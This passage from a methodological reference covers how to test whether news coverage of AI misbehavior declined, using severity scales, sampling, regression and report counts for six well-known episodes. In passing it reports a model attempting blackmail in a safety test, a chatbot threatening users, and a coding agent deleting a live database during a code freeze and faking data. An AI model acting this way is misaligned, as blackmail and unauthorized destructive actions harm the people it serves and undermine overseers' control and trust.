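Suppose a chatbot harmed three people in 2023 and a similar one harmed three people in 2025. In 2023 the press published 300 articles, and reporters found all three victims. In 2025 it published 100 and found one. Raters who read those articles might give the first episode a 4 and the second a 2. A regression would then attribute much of the drop in coverage to the second episode's apparent mildness, even though the episode looked mild because it got less coverage. The tracker's rules add to the problem, because "negligible" includes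 incidents with no reported harm of a given type, so an episode that journalists barely investigated will get low ratings by default.

MIT's test could not have detected this bias because both experts read the same reports and were told to use nothing else. Paeth and colleagues reviewed more than 750 AIID incidents and concluded that uncertainty about the severity and extent of harm is unavoidable in incident reporting. This uncertainty is a bigger problem here than in most uses of the database because it is probably greatest for the episodes that got the least coverage.

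### Scoring harm, novelty and danger separately

A scale of harm also misses much of what makes AI misbehavior newsworthy. Claude's attempted blackmail would score 1 in every category because the company and its staff were fictional, so nobody was harmed. Most alarming results from safety tests would score the same. If such results made up a larger share of the episodes in 2025 than in 2023, coverage in 2025 would look high relative to the harm done, which could hide a real decline in coverage.

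Existing scales handle potential harm in two ways. OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) grades it separately from actual harm, using "hazard" and "serious hazard" for potential harm and "incident", "serious incident" and "disaster" for actual harm. An older scale in the AI Incident Database combines the two, so "moderate" covers both people who were injured and people who were "nearly injured". A combined scale gives near misses some weight, but researchers using it cannot tell whether the press responded to actual or potential harm.

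Using a scale made for another purpose is even worse. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* tried weighting 75 self-driving car incidents by severity, using a rating of their effect on national security. Under that rating, 72 were negligible or minor and none were severe, although they included the 2016 death of a person in a Tesla and the 2018 death of a person hit by an Uber test car. The paper lists this among the rating's limitations.

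A better method would be to write a short, neutral summary of each episode and have several people score it on three separate questions. The AIID's descriptions could be a starting point, since Atherton and McGregor tell editors to keep them neutral and not to reproduce a source's rhetoric. But editors write them from press reports, and the summaries should instead draw on company statements, court filings and technical reports where possible. They should leave out the date, the company's name and any mention of public reaction. Raters should see the episodes in random order and say which ones they recognize. Almost everyone will recognize "MechaHitler", so the researcher should check whether familiar episodes get systematically different scores.

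The scores might look like this (they are only illustrations):

| | Harm done | Novelty at the time | Implied danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot insults its users | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Coding agent deletes a company's data | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Model attempts blackmail in a safety test | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| User dies after a chatbot encouraged self-harm | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Judged on harm alone, the first and third episodes are identical, but few editors would consider them equally important. To assess implied danger, raters could answer a fixed question, such as how much harm would follow if a more capable system did the same thing outside a test. Hindsight will influence their answers, because a rater in late 2026 knows what AI agents went on to do.

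Novelty needs the most care, because habituation is a response to lost novelty, and a regression that adjusts for novelty would remove the effect it is meant to measure. If the fifth threatening chatbot gets less coverage than the second because it is less novel, that is evidence of habituation. Researchers should therefore leave novelty out of the main adjustment and add it afterward to help explain why coverage fell. If the decline disappears once novelty is included, repetition is the likely cause. A count of similar episodes in the previous two years would be a more objective measure of novelty than raters' impressions.

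### Reporting propensity as the target

The three-part breakdown of incident counts described earlier appears in both Mengesha and colleagues' framework and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, which borrow their methods from epidemiology. In symbols:

recorded incidents = uses of AI × harmful events per use × share of harmful events recorded

Both papers want to know whether AI is becoming more dangerous, which depends on the middle term. They treat the last term, reporting propensity, as a nuisance to remove. For a study of attention, reporting propensity is the quantity of interest. Since the first two terms multiply to give the number of harmful events, the formula simplifies to:

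share of harmful events recorded = recorded incidents ÷ harmful events

A researcher with an independent count of harmful events therefore doesn't need to know how much people use AI.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that comparing two periods is more reliable than estimating either one alone, because stable biases in reporting cancel out. Assuming stable biases is sensible for their purpose, but a study of attention can't do so, because it measures whether reporting changed.

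They estimate that there were 2.4 million harmful chatbot conversations about self-harm in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Their search of the AIID, excluding safety tests and articles about general patterns, found two individual cases for 2024 and six for 2025, or roughly 0.8 and 1.5 recorded cases per million harmful conversations. In the OECD's monitor, they found one case for 2024 and three for 2025 after removing duplicates, or roughly 0.4 and 0.75 per million. Both rates nearly doubled, whereas waning attention would have lowered them.

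This evidence is weak. If reporting had not changed, two or fewer of the eight AIID cases would fall in 2024 by chance about 37 percent of the time. Mengesha and colleagues also allow that their estimates of harmful conversations could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, which is more than the change in the rate. The recorded cases were mostly suicides and other self-harm, so the rate would also rise if a larger share of harmful conversations ended that way. The rate measures only whether an event was recorded, so each case could have received fewer articles than before.

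### The self-driving car benchmark

California's mandatory collision reports for self-driving cars are a better outside count. Besides correlating the monthly totals, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* sorted each month from January 2019 to February 2025 into one of six phases, once using the AIID's incidents and once using California's collision reports. The phases run from no evidence of harm, through rapid growth, to harm that is rare and under control.

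The two versions agreed on 15.3 percent of months, compared with the 9.7 percent expected by chance. By the formula above, kappa is (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097), or 0.062. The AIID alone would therefore have been almost no help in identifying the phase that the collision reports indicated.

The low kappa is partly a result of the method, because the AIID has so few incidents. It had no more than four self-driving incidents in any month, while the state recorded as many as 22 collisions in a month. The AIID's version put 54 percent of months in the phase for no evidence of harm, which the state's version never used, so those months could not match. The two versions agreed on about a third of the remaining months. The kappa therefore doesn't measure how heavily the press covered a typical crash.

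Media attention and harm can diverge, as they did after the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations in October 2023, when one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Yet the AIID recorded slightly more self-driving incidents in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. The paper attributes this rise to a surge in media coverage, though the rise was small enough that it could be due to chance.

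The paper also found that reports appeared a mean of 170 days after an incident, though a few very late reports dominate that average. The paper's fitted curve implies a median delay of about 17 days, with roughly 40 percent of reports appearing after more than 30 days. Many of the late reports probably concern lawsuits, investigations and anniversaries, which are more likely to follow a death than minor damage. A thirty-day coverage window would therefore cut off more of the coverage of severe episodes than of mild ones. Repeating the comparison with a window of six months or a year, for episodes old enough, would show whether the thirty-day cutoff affects the result.

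California's filings can also be used to rate severity without relying on press coverage, which can influence the ratings in the MIT tracker. The paper recommends established crash scales such as KABCO, which road-safety agencies use and which has five levels (death, incapacitating injury, lesser injury, possible injury, and property damage only). A researcher could rate each collision from the official record, count the articles about it, and compare coverage in 2023 and 2025 within each level. The result would apply only to cars, though, and people may lose interest in robotaxi accidents faster or more slowly than in hostile chatbots.

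### Coverage of terrorist attacks with deaths held constant

Research on terrorism shows how to separate the effect of casualties from other influences on coverage. In *Why Do Some Terrorist Attacks Receive More Media Attention Than Others?*, Kearns, Betus and Lemieux (2019) began with 170 attacks in the United States from 2006 to 2015 listed in the Global Terrorism Database. They merged attacks by the same perpetrators, because the press had covered those together, which left 136 episodes. They searched American newspapers in LexisNexis and the CNN.com archive, and kept only articles whose main subject was the attack, its perpetrators or its victims.

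This left 3,541 articles, an average of 26 per episode. The median was only 3.5, and 36 episodes had no articles at all. Two episodes, the Boston Marathon bombing and the shooting at Fort Hood, accounted for about a quarter of the total. Kearns and colleagues used negative binomial regression, a method for counts that vary widely from case to case. Each of these estimates holds the other three factors constant:

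| | Change in coverage |
|---|---|
| Each additional death | +46% |
| Government or police target | +211% |
| Perpetrator arrested | +287% |
| Muslim perpetrator | +357% |

Leaving out the Boston and Fort Hood attacks changed the results little. Without them, each death added 53 percent to an attack's coverage, and a Muslim perpetrator added 369 percent.

Deaths clearly affect coverage, but coverage still varies widely when the number of deaths is held constant. Who was responsible made more difference than three additional deaths. A Muslim perpetrator raised coverage by 758 percent in five major national outlets and by 228 percent in others. For AI, the equivalent may be the company involved. A chatbot owned by Elon Musk will probably draw more articles than an equally offensive one from an unknown startup, so a comparison between years should also allow for how prominent each company was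 before its episode.

Kearns and colleagues explain that an arrest increases coverage because charges, a trial and a sentence give the press more events to report. Lawsuits and official inquiries would do the same for AI episodes. If families sued over more chatbot deaths in 2025 than in 2023, the added legal news could hide declining interest in the deaths themselves.

The study did not test whether coverage changed over the years, and its models have no term for time. Adding one would not be enough to test for habituation, because the researchers counted articles up to the end of 2016. An attack in 2006 therefore had ten years to accumulate articles, while an attack in late 2015 had little more than a year. Counting articles about the same attacks over a fixed period after each attack would make a good test.

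### Matching and regression

*Matching* holds severity constant by pairing each later episode with an earlier one that did the same kind of harm to about the same degree. The researcher then compares the two counts in each pair. These pairs are invented:

| | Reports in 2023 | Reports in 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot insults its users | 200 | 90 | 0.45 |
| Coding agent deletes a company's data | 120 | 90 | 0.75 |
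| User dies after a chatbot encouraged self-harm | 300 | 330 | 1.10 |

The typical ratio (the cube root of the three multiplied together) is 0.72, a decline of 28 percent. But across the pairs, the decline is greatest for the mildest episode and absent for the worst. That would resemble the pattern Weimann and Brosius described for terrorism, in which news coverage falls off for routine attacks but not for deadly ones.

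*Regression adjustment* uses every episode, paired or not, and estimates the effect of each factor from all of them together. A simple model would be:

log(expected reports) = a + b × years since 2023 + s × harm + d × implied danger + p × company's prominence

Here *b* is the yearly change that severity and fame do not explain, and it is negative if attention is waning. This version assumes the same proportional decline for mild and severe episodes. Testing for a pattern like the one in the pairs above requires another term that lets *b* vary with harm.

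Matching lets readers look at the pairs and judge whether the episodes are comparable. It also shows where no comparison is possible. Claude's blackmail may have no counterpart in 2023, and the researcher would then have to leave it out. A regression would still give an answer by extending a line beyond the data, but that answer can be far off. For example, the figure from Kearns and colleagues of 46 percent more coverage per death implies that an attack with nine deaths gets 30 times the coverage of an otherwise identical attack with none, yet more than four-fifths of the episodes in their data had no deaths.

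Matching discards episodes, which is a problem because there are few episodes of AI misbehavior to begin with. Matching on several characteristics at once, such as the kind of harm, its degree and the company's prominence, may leave only a handful of pairs. Regression handles several characteristics better, but it also becomes unreliable when they are correlated. Kearns and colleagues could not comfortably include both deaths and injuries in a model, because attacks with many deaths tended to have many injuries.

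Neither method corrects for noise in the ratings. Suppose true severity averages 2 in 2023 and 3 in 2025, and a researcher pairs two episodes that both received a 3. The 2023 rating is more likely to be an overestimate, because most episodes that year were milder. If only 30 percent of the variation in ratings is real, as in the earlier example, the true severity of an episode rated 3 averages 2.3 in 2023 and 3 in 2025. The paired episodes therefore differ by 0.7 of a step on average, and regression would leave the same difference.

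A sensible plan is to drop episodes that have no counterpart in the other year, run the regression on the rest, and publish the matched pairs alongside it. The researcher can also calculate how much milder the later episodes would have to be to explain the whole decline. If each step of severity raises coverage by 50 percent, the average episode would have to be 1.7 steps milder on a five-step scale to explain a halving of coverage. Random errors largely cancel in a yearly average, so even noisy ratings could reveal a change that large, provided the raters did not base their view of the harm on the coverage.

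## Testing for a decline across episodes

Comparing two episodes can't reveal a trend, because any two episodes differ in many ways. Testing the claim requires many episodes from each year, and the way researchers choose them can by itself determine the result.

### Choosing the episodes

Bing's threats and Grok's antisemitic posts are easy to remember because the press covered them heavily. Researchers who choose episodes from memory therefore *select on the outcome*, since the amount of coverage they want to measure also affects which episodes they include.

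Suppose ten episodes in 2023 received 1,000, 500, 300, 200, 150, 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 reports, and ten episodes in 2025 received the same numbers. Someone writing at the end of 2025 might remember the top three from 2023 but the top six from 2025, because those are more recent. The remembered episodes average 600 reports in 2023 and 375 in 2025, so coverage appears to have fallen by 38 percent even though it hadn't changed.

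Setting a minimum amount of coverage can cause the opposite error. Suppose each episode in 2025 received half as many reports as its counterpart in 2023, and a researcher keeps only episodes with at least 200 reports. If four episodes from 2023 qualify, averaging 500 reports, and two from 2025 qualify, averaging 375, the measured decline is 25 percent instead of the true 50 percent.

In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes tested the arguments of three well-known political science studies on cases chosen without regard to the outcome. Each time, her conclusions differed from the original ones.

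The remedy is a *sampling frame*, a list of events that doesn't depend on how heavily the press covered them. In *Images of protest*, McCarthy, McPhail and Smith compared police records of demonstrations in Washington, D.C., in 1982 and 1991 with coverage in two newspapers and on three television networks. The police recorded demonstrations whether or not a reporter came, and most of the demonstrations received no coverage. Because the researchers had the same kind of list for both years, they could also check whether the media's choices had changed. The media favored large demonstrations on popular issues in both years, though the issues changed.

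AI misbehavior has no equivalent of the police records, but several sources could supply part of a list:

| Source | Episodes it can add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Incident trackers | Many kinds, from many companies | Nearly every entry has already had some coverage |
| System cards, which developers publish with new models | Misbehavior in safety tests | Developers choose what to test and disclose |
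| Companies' incident notices | Product failures, with dates and technical details | A company may publish one because journalists are asking |
| Court filings | Serious harm to particular people | They often appear long after the harm |
| Regulators' public records | Minor events as well as serious ones | They cover self-driving cars but not chatbots |

Some official records are of limited use for this test. California requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services, but CalMatters (2025) reports that the public can't obtain the contents through records requests and that even legislators may receive redacted versions. The office's first annual report on these incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Because the law dates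 from 2025, reports made under it can't provide a list for 2023. Developers also report serious incidents to European authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues note that those authorities have no mandate to combine the reports or share them with the public.

Financial filings don't solve the problem either. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with companies' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The sample excluded private companies, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. Filings also tend to disclose kinds of risk rather than specific incidents, so a filing that matches an incident doesn't necessarily describe it. Companies' own totals, such as the number of accounts Anthropic bans, partly reflect how much the companies spend on detection, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*.

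The best available sampling frame is probably a combination of system cards, company notices, court filings and trackers, with duplicates removed. The researcher would write a rule for what counts as misbehavior, group the episodes by severity, and draw a random sample from each group in each year. Grouping ensures that the sample includes serious episodes, which are far rarer than minor ones. An episode that no outlet in the panel covered stays in the sample with a count of zero.

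Whether an episode received any coverage and how much it received are separate questions, and both matter here. Wouters (2013) notes in *From street to screen* that most earlier studies of protests recorded only whether an event received coverage, although the amount varied greatly. Editors might ignore more of the minor episodes in 2025 while covering the major ones as heavily as before, and a single average would not show which of the two had changed.

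### Why a plain average misleads

Some events get far more news coverage than others. *From Incidents to Insights* found between 1 and 58 reports per incident in the AI Incident Database. *How Loud Rumbles Hit Newsstands* (2026) identified 4,567 news events about landslides in German media, and the median event had between one and three articles, depending on the continent. *When it Rains, it Pours* (2023) examined "media storms", or sudden surges of coverage, the largest of which contained more than 1,000 articles.

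One heavily covered episode can reverse the apparent trend. Suppose nine of ten episodes in 2023 received 20 reports each and the tenth received 820, while all ten episodes in 2025 received 40 each. The average falls 60 percent, from 100 to 40, even though every episode in 2025 received twice as many reports as nine of the ten in 2023.

Averaging the logarithms of the counts and converting back gives a better idea of the typical episode. On this scale, a rise from 20 reports to 40 has the same weight as a rise from 400 to 800. The typical count in the example rises from 29 to 40. But zero has no logarithm, and 36 of the 136 terrorism episodes that Kearns and colleagues studied had no articles.

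The *negative binomial* model that they used accepts zeros and allows for very uneven counts. The simplest model for counts, the Poisson model, assumes that the variance equals the mean. The terrorism episodes averaged 26 articles, so a Poisson model with no other information would expect a standard deviation of about 5. The actual figure was 62. A Poisson model would in effect treat the 460 articles about the Boston Marathon bombing as 460 separate pieces of evidence, when a single attack prompted them all. The negative binomial model adds a term for the extra variation:

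variance = mean + k × mean²

The larger *k* is, the more the counts vary between otherwise similar episodes, and the wider the margin of error around any trend. A huge episode can still distort the estimate. With year as its only predictor, the model would estimate a 60 percent fall in the example above, because it too compares averages. Researchers should therefore repeat the analysis without the largest episodes, as Kearns and colleagues did, and also report the result on the log scale.

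### A model of reports per episode

A full model for AI episodes would combine the adjustments from earlier sections:

log(expected reports) = a + b × years since 2023 + s × severity + type + p × company's prominence + n × news pressure + c × log(AI articles)

| Term | What it represents |
|---|---|
| *a* | The starting level of coverage |
| *b* × years since 2023 | The yearly change that nothing else in the model explains |
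| *s* × severity | The additional coverage for each step of severity |
| type | A separate level for each kind of episode, since a threatening chatbot may make a livelier story than a deleted database |
| *p* × company's prominence | How much the press was already writing about the company |
| *n* × news pressure | Competition from other big stories during the coverage window |
| *c* × log(AI articles) | The growth of AI news |

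If *b* is −0.35, for example, coverage of otherwise similar episodes falls by about 30 percent a year, or by half over two years.

The model could instead include a separate baseline for each company, which would control for everything that stays constant about a company, including its owner's fame. The estimated trend would then depend entirely on companies with episodes at different dates, so a company whose only episode was in 2025 would not help determine whether attention had declined.

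With five types of episode, the model already has ten numbers to estimate, plus *k*. Thirty episodes would provide only three episodes for each of those ten numbers. A small study should merge similar types and try a few plausible values of *c* instead of estimating it.

### An episode's place in the sequence

Even with these adjustments, the calendar year is a poor test of habituation. The Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of the field, counted 149 AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026). AI news, the use of AI, and the kinds and severity of incidents also changed during those years. If any of these is measured badly, for example because the severity ratings are noisy, *b* will include part of its effect.

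Habituation depends on how many similar episodes people have already heard about, so a sharper test uses an episode's *rank*, its position among episodes of the same type. Grok's antisemitic posts were at least the third episode of their type. *From Incidents to Insights* describes two earlier ones, in which Microsoft's Tay posted racist and antisemitic comments within a day of its release in 2016 and a chatbot from the Russian company Yandex gave racist and violent replies. Replit's agent deleted a customer's database in the same month as Grok's posts, but that type of episode had few well-known predecessors. Habituation should have reduced coverage of Grok more than coverage of Replit, whereas the growth of AI news should have affected both.

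Two episodes can't settle the matter, but a model with many could include this term:

h × log(rank)

If *h* is −0.5, the second episode of a type gets 71 percent as much coverage as the first, and the fourth gets half as much. The model would also replace the yearly trend with a separate level for each year, to remove whatever affected all AI episodes equally that year, including a change in the news database. These levels would hide any decline in a test based on dates, but a decline across episodes can still be measured because episodes of different ranks happen in the same year.

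Novelty, habituation and growth predict different sequences. Here *novelty* means a bonus that only the first episode of a type receives. In this invented example, similar episodes occur every six months:

| Episode | Novelty | Habituation | Growth of AI news |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Second | 100 | 141 | 220 |
| Third | 100 | 115 | 242 |
| Fourth | 100 | 100 | 266 |
| Fifth | 100 | 89 | 293 |
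| First of a new type, in the same month as the fourth | 200 | 200 | 266 |

Novelty causes a single drop in coverage after the first episode, while habituation keeps reducing it, so a researcher who compared only the first two episodes would mistake a novelty bonus for the start of a long decline. If growth is the only effect, an episode's rank makes no difference, and the new type gets the same coverage as the fourth episode of the old one. Several of these effects may occur together.

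Repetition can also make an episode more newsworthy. *From Incidents to Insights* quotes an article about a Tesla on Autopilot that hit a parked police car. The journalist noted that this was the third reported collision of that kind with an emergency vehicle and questioned why Tesla could offer an unfinished system. Once failures form a pattern, reporters can hold someone responsible for them. If this effect is strong, *h* will be positive, at least for the first few episodes.

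The result depends on how researchers define a type. Grok's posts were at least the third episode of a chatbot producing hateful text, but might be the first of a chatbot praising Hitler on its owner's social network. If the types are narrow enough, every episode is the first of its kind. The AI Incident Database's rule for "variants", which requires similar systems, causes and harms, is a reasonable starting point. Software could help find earlier episodes of the same type. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that ranks the database's incidents by how closely their text resembles a new report. Its purpose is to help editors attach each report to the right incident, but a person could also check the list for earlier episodes.

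Researchers also have to decide which earlier episodes to count. Few readers in 2025 had thought about Tay recently, and readers can't have tired of episodes they never heard about. One version of the rank could count all earlier episodes, and another could count only those from the previous two years that received substantial coverage.

Within a single type, rank and date always rise together, so the test needs several types that began at different times. Later data may suit it better than data from 2023 to 2025. Editors of the AI Incident Database (2026) noticed a pronounced cluster of incidents involving AI agents among those added from February to April 2026, so episodes are now accumulating for a type that started later than hostile chatbots.

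### How many episodes a test needs

A study with only a few episodes can easily miss a real decline. For a simple comparison of two years on the log scale, the number of episodes needed is roughly:

episodes per year = 2 × (2.8 × spread ÷ log of the change)²

The *spread* is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the report counts. The 2.8 combines the conventional standards of a 5 percent chance of finding a change when there was none and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one, known as 80 percent *power*.

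If the spread is 1.3, for example, an episode one standard deviation above the average has 3.7 times the typical coverage. With 15 episodes in each year, the test could then reliably detect only a change of about 3.8-fold or more, such as a fall from 380 reports to 100. Detecting a halving would take about 55 episodes a year.

The real spread may well be larger. Kearns and colleagues list the number of articles for every terrorism episode, and the logarithms of the 100 nonzero counts have a standard deviation of 1.67. Chołoniewski, Sienkiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Modelling of temporal fluctuation scaling in online news network*, fitted curves to the number of articles per news event in 2016 for 11 subjects, including Brexit-related topics and soccer. Their equivalent parameter ranged from 1.40 to 1.74, though it describes the fitted curve and not the counts themselves. Using the terrorism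 figure makes the requirements much harder to meet:

| Spread | Smallest change detectable with 15 episodes a year | Episodes a year needed to detect a halving |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (illustrative) | 3.8-fold | 55 |
| 1.67 (terrorism episodes) | 5.5-fold | 91 |
| 1.18 (terrorism episodes, if other factors explain half the variance) | 3.3-fold | 46 |

Severity and company prominence are worth measuring even if they didn't change between the years. If they explain half the variance in coverage, adjusting for them halves the number of episodes the study needs, as the last row shows.

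With a spread of 1.67 and 15 episodes a year, a study would detect a true halving only about one time in five. The measured decline would have to be at least about 70 percent to be statistically significant, so any study of that size that found a significant decline would overstate the true one.

There may be too few episodes from 2023 to detect a decline. In the AI Incident Database's batch from early 2026, about a fifth of the incidents involved chatbots, agents or physical machines. If the same share of the AI Index's incidents from earlier years were misbehavior, there would be about 30 episodes from 2023 and 72 from 2025. With a spread of 1.67, the smallest detectable change would be about 2.8-fold. Adding episodes from 2025 would help only a little, because even an unlimited number would lower this threshold only to about 2.3-fold. If other factors explained half the variance, the 30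 and 72 episodes would be barely enough to detect a halving. Finding neglected episodes from 2023 in court filings and company documents would therefore help the study more than collecting recent ones.

### Limiting the researcher's choices

Someone who expects a decline can find one by trying enough methods. Suppose a researcher could reasonably use:

- a coverage window of 10, 30 or 180 days
- a panel of established outlets, a panel of outlets prominent in 2025, or both
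- search rules that count every mention of an episode, or only those in the headline or first three paragraphs
- a value of 0, 0.5 or 1 for *c*, the adjustment for the growth of AI news

That makes 54 combinations. If attention hadn't changed and the 54 results were independent, the chance that at least one would be significant at the 5 percent level would be 94 percent. The real chance is lower because the combinations use many of the same articles, but it is still well above 5 percent. A researcher could choose a window that gives a significant result without being dishonest, because a window that produces the expected result can easily seem the most sensible.

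*Advance registration* reduces this freedom. Before counting, the researcher publishes a dated plan that names the sampling frame, the types of episode, the severity scale, the outlets, the search rules and the main version of the model. It should also state the smallest decline that would matter. Registration works less well for past events than for an experiment, because the researcher already knows some of the results, such as the heavy coverage of Sydney. The researcher can develop the search rules on episodes from 2024 and leave those from 2023 and 2025 uncounted until the plan is public. A stronger version would register predictions about episodes that haven't happened yet.

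The other remedy is to report every reasonable combination. In *Specification Curve*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) propose that researchers list all the justified ways of analyzing the data, plot the results in order of size with the choices behind each one, and then test the whole set together. If every large decline comes from the 10-day window, the plot makes that obvious, and readers can conclude that follow-up coverage declined less than the first burst.

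For the last step, a researcher studying AI episodes could randomly reassign the years among comparable episodes 1,000 times and rerun all 54 analyses after each reshuffle. If the median of the 54 results showed a decline as large as the real decline in only 20 of the 1,000 reshuffled datasets, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Counting how many of the 54 analyses show a decline would be misleading because the analyses aren't independent.

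Every combination must also test the same claim. For instance, a plot of reports per episode shouldn't include misbehavior's share of all AI news. Including weak methods for completeness would also distort the results, because ten analyses based on a database that lost its largest newspapers would add ten false declines.

### Results that would confirm or refute a decline

The pattern across several measures is more informative than any one of them:

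| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Reports per episode fall in one database but not in another | A change in the database |
| Reports and front-page stories fall, but searches and page views hold steady | Editors lost interest and the public did not |
| Every measure falls, and so does coverage of scandals outside AI | A general change in news or audiences |
| Every measure falls for AI misbehavior only, but rank makes no difference | Some other change specific to AI misbehavior, such as unmeasured differences in severity |
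| Every measure falls as rank rises, and new types of episode still get full attention | Habituation |

The last pattern, which would confirm the claim in its strongest form, is a decline that holds for episodes of equal severity, in a fixed panel of outlets, and in weeks without much competing news. The decline should also appear in most of the registered combinations, and coverage of new AI models should not have fallen as much.

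Failing to find a decline isn't enough to refute the claim. If 15 episodes in each year had the same typical coverage, with a spread of 1.67, the 95 percent margin of error would range from a 70 percent fall to more than a tripling, so the result would still be compatible with a large decline. A study needs about 91 episodes a year to rule out a halving when coverage hasn't changed, the same number it needs to detect a halving.

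The claim would fail if a study of that size found little or no change in both press and public measures, with margins of error narrow enough to rule out a meaningful decline. It would also fail if an apparent decline disappeared when the researcher compared equally severe episodes, as long as the severity ratings didn't depend on the coverage. Steady or rising attention to later episodes of the same type would count against habituation in particular, even if total coverage of AI misbehavior had fallen.

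## The best-known episodes compared

The published figures for the six episodes listed at the start of this reference are too sparse to show whether attention rose or fell. Five of the six have a report count in the AI Incident Database (AIID). That count rises sharply from Bing to Grok, falls sharply from Gemini to Replit, and barely changes from Gemini to Grok.

### The available figures

The AI Incident Database's counts need some cleaning before they can be compared, because some of the reports are not news articles. Bing's chatbot threatened users, including a student in Germany who had posted its hidden rules. The database's entry on these threats, *Bing AI Search Tool Reportedly Declared Threats against Users*, has seven reports, but two are tweets by people the chatbot threatened, which leaves five articles.

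The AI Incident Database's entry on Gemini's pictures, *Seeming Pattern of Gemini Bias and Sociotechnical Training Failures Harm Google's Reputation*, lists 35 reports. They include Google's own blog post, three articles about Gemini's written answers, and one about similar pictures from a Meta tool. Removing those five leaves 30.

The AI Incident Database's *Google AI Reportedly Delivering Confidently Incorrect and Harmful Information* lists seven reports for the glue advice, but one is about an earlier mistake in a product demonstration, which leaves six.

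The AI Incident Database lists 34 reports under *Grok Chatbot Reportedly Posts Antisemitic Statements Praising Hitler on X*, but one *New York Times* essay appears among them twice.

Replit's coding agent deleted data on more than 1,200 executives, according to Fortune (2025). The AI Incident Database entry *LLM-Driven Replit Agent Reportedly Executed Unauthorized Destructive Commands During Code Freeze* has 5 reports, all articles about the deletion.

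Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal an engineer's affair in a test with a fictional scenario, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*. The AI Incident Database (AIID) archived HuffPost's article about the test, *Amazon-Backed AI Model Would Try To Blackmail Engineers* (2025), but did not attach it to an incident. The database's *Anthropic* page still had no entry for the blackmail on 2 December 2026.

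In the table, a dash marks a gap:

| Episode | AIID reports (date of count) | Articles after cleaning | Articles in AIM | Front-page placement | Search or social-media figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing, February 2023 | 7 (5 December 2026) | 5 | – | – | – |
| Gemini, February 2024 | 35 (22 August 2026) | 30 | – | – | – |
| AI Overviews, May 2024 | 7 (1 September 2026) | 6 | – | – | – |
| Claude, May 2025 | No incident (2 December 2026) | – | – | – | – |
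| Grok, July 2025 | 34 (23 August 2026) | 33 | About 800 (rough estimate) | – | – |
| Replit, July 2025 | 5 (5 September 2026) | 5 | – | – | – |

Claude's entry is blank rather than zero because the AIID's rules usually exclude errors that stay inside testing. Willison writes in *Agentic Misalignment* that the blackmail "attracted a lot of media attention" but gives no figures. Counting Claude as zero would lower the 2025 average from 19.5 reports per episode to 13, compared with 21 for 2024.

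The front-page column would be the easiest to fill, because the *New York Times* supplies print page numbers. The AIID's entries already include seven different *Times* articles: one about Bing, two about AI Overviews and four about Grok. They include none about Gemini or Replit, but that may reflect what the editors collected more than what the newspaper published.

The AI Overviews episode has an unusually clean search term. Besides the glue advice, the feature gave a notorious answer to the question "How many rocks should I eat?" Google's *AI Overviews* says practically no one had searched for that question before screenshots of the answer spread, and cites Google Trends as confirmation. If so, there is almost no ordinary search interest to subtract, and nearly all the later searches came from people who had heard about the episode.

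Social-media posts about AI Overviews would be harder to interpret. Google reports that people also shared many faked screenshots, including dangerous advice about smoking while pregnant, so a count of posts would include reactions to answers that AI Overviews never gave.

### What the OECD's figure for Grok includes

AIM has entries related to four of the episodes, but only the Grok entry gives even a rough total. The Bing entry covers the leak of the chatbot's hidden instructions, not the threats. The OECD's *Google Gemini AI Generates Biased and Offensive Outputs* (2024) covers Gemini, and its *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) covers Replit.

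The OECD's *Grok AI Spreads Politically Biased and Antisemitic Content After 'Improvements'* (2025) appears, from its length, to contain about 800 articles, more than twenty times as many as the AIID. Many of them don't belong in a count of the episode. Ten of the first 32 are about other Grok stories, such as its claims about who was to blame for deaths in the Texas floods, a Turkish investigation into insults against President Erdoğan, and a film clip it misidentified. Another five repeat an article from elsewhere in the list. One TechCrunch headline appears five times, including on a discussion forum and a personal blog.

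That leaves 17 of the 32, or about half. If the whole entry were similar, it would contain roughly 425 relevant articles. However, the first 32 are mostly from 6 to 8 July, before or just after the "MechaHitler" posts appeared, so a larger share of later articles may be relevant.

The entry also misses some coverage. Articles about the antisemitic posts appear in at least two later entries, the OECD's *Grok 4 AI Criticized for Biased and Harmful Outputs* (2025) and *Grok AI Spreads Misinformation and Antisemitic Content* (2025). The second also covers Grok's false claims about photographs from Gaza. AIM's four-day limit on adding articles to an event would produce this kind of split. A fair count would require merging the entries, removing the unrelated stories and doing the same for Bing.

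### Differences that come from the AIID

Bing's count of 7 is low partly because the AIID split the episode into three entries. The second has 5 reports, including The Verge's article calling the chatbot an "emotionally manipulative liar". The third has at least 5, including the *New York Times* column about the chatbot declaring its love, which is probably the best-known article about the episode. Excluding tweets and Microsoft's own blog post, the three entries together have at least 13 articles, compared with 5 in the first entry alone.

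Khoa Lam edited the entry for Bing's threats, and Daniel Atherton edited those for Gemini, AI Overviews, Grok and Replit. Editors can differ in how many articles they consider worth adding, which may also explain part of the gap between Bing and the later episodes.

Older entries show that the counts follow public attention only loosely. The AIID has 29 reports about a security robot that fell into a fountain in 2017 and 28 about Microsoft's Tay in 2016. The robot has about four times as many reports as Bing's threats, but it is unlikely to have received four times as much press attention. The older method of collecting articles probably explains much of the difference.

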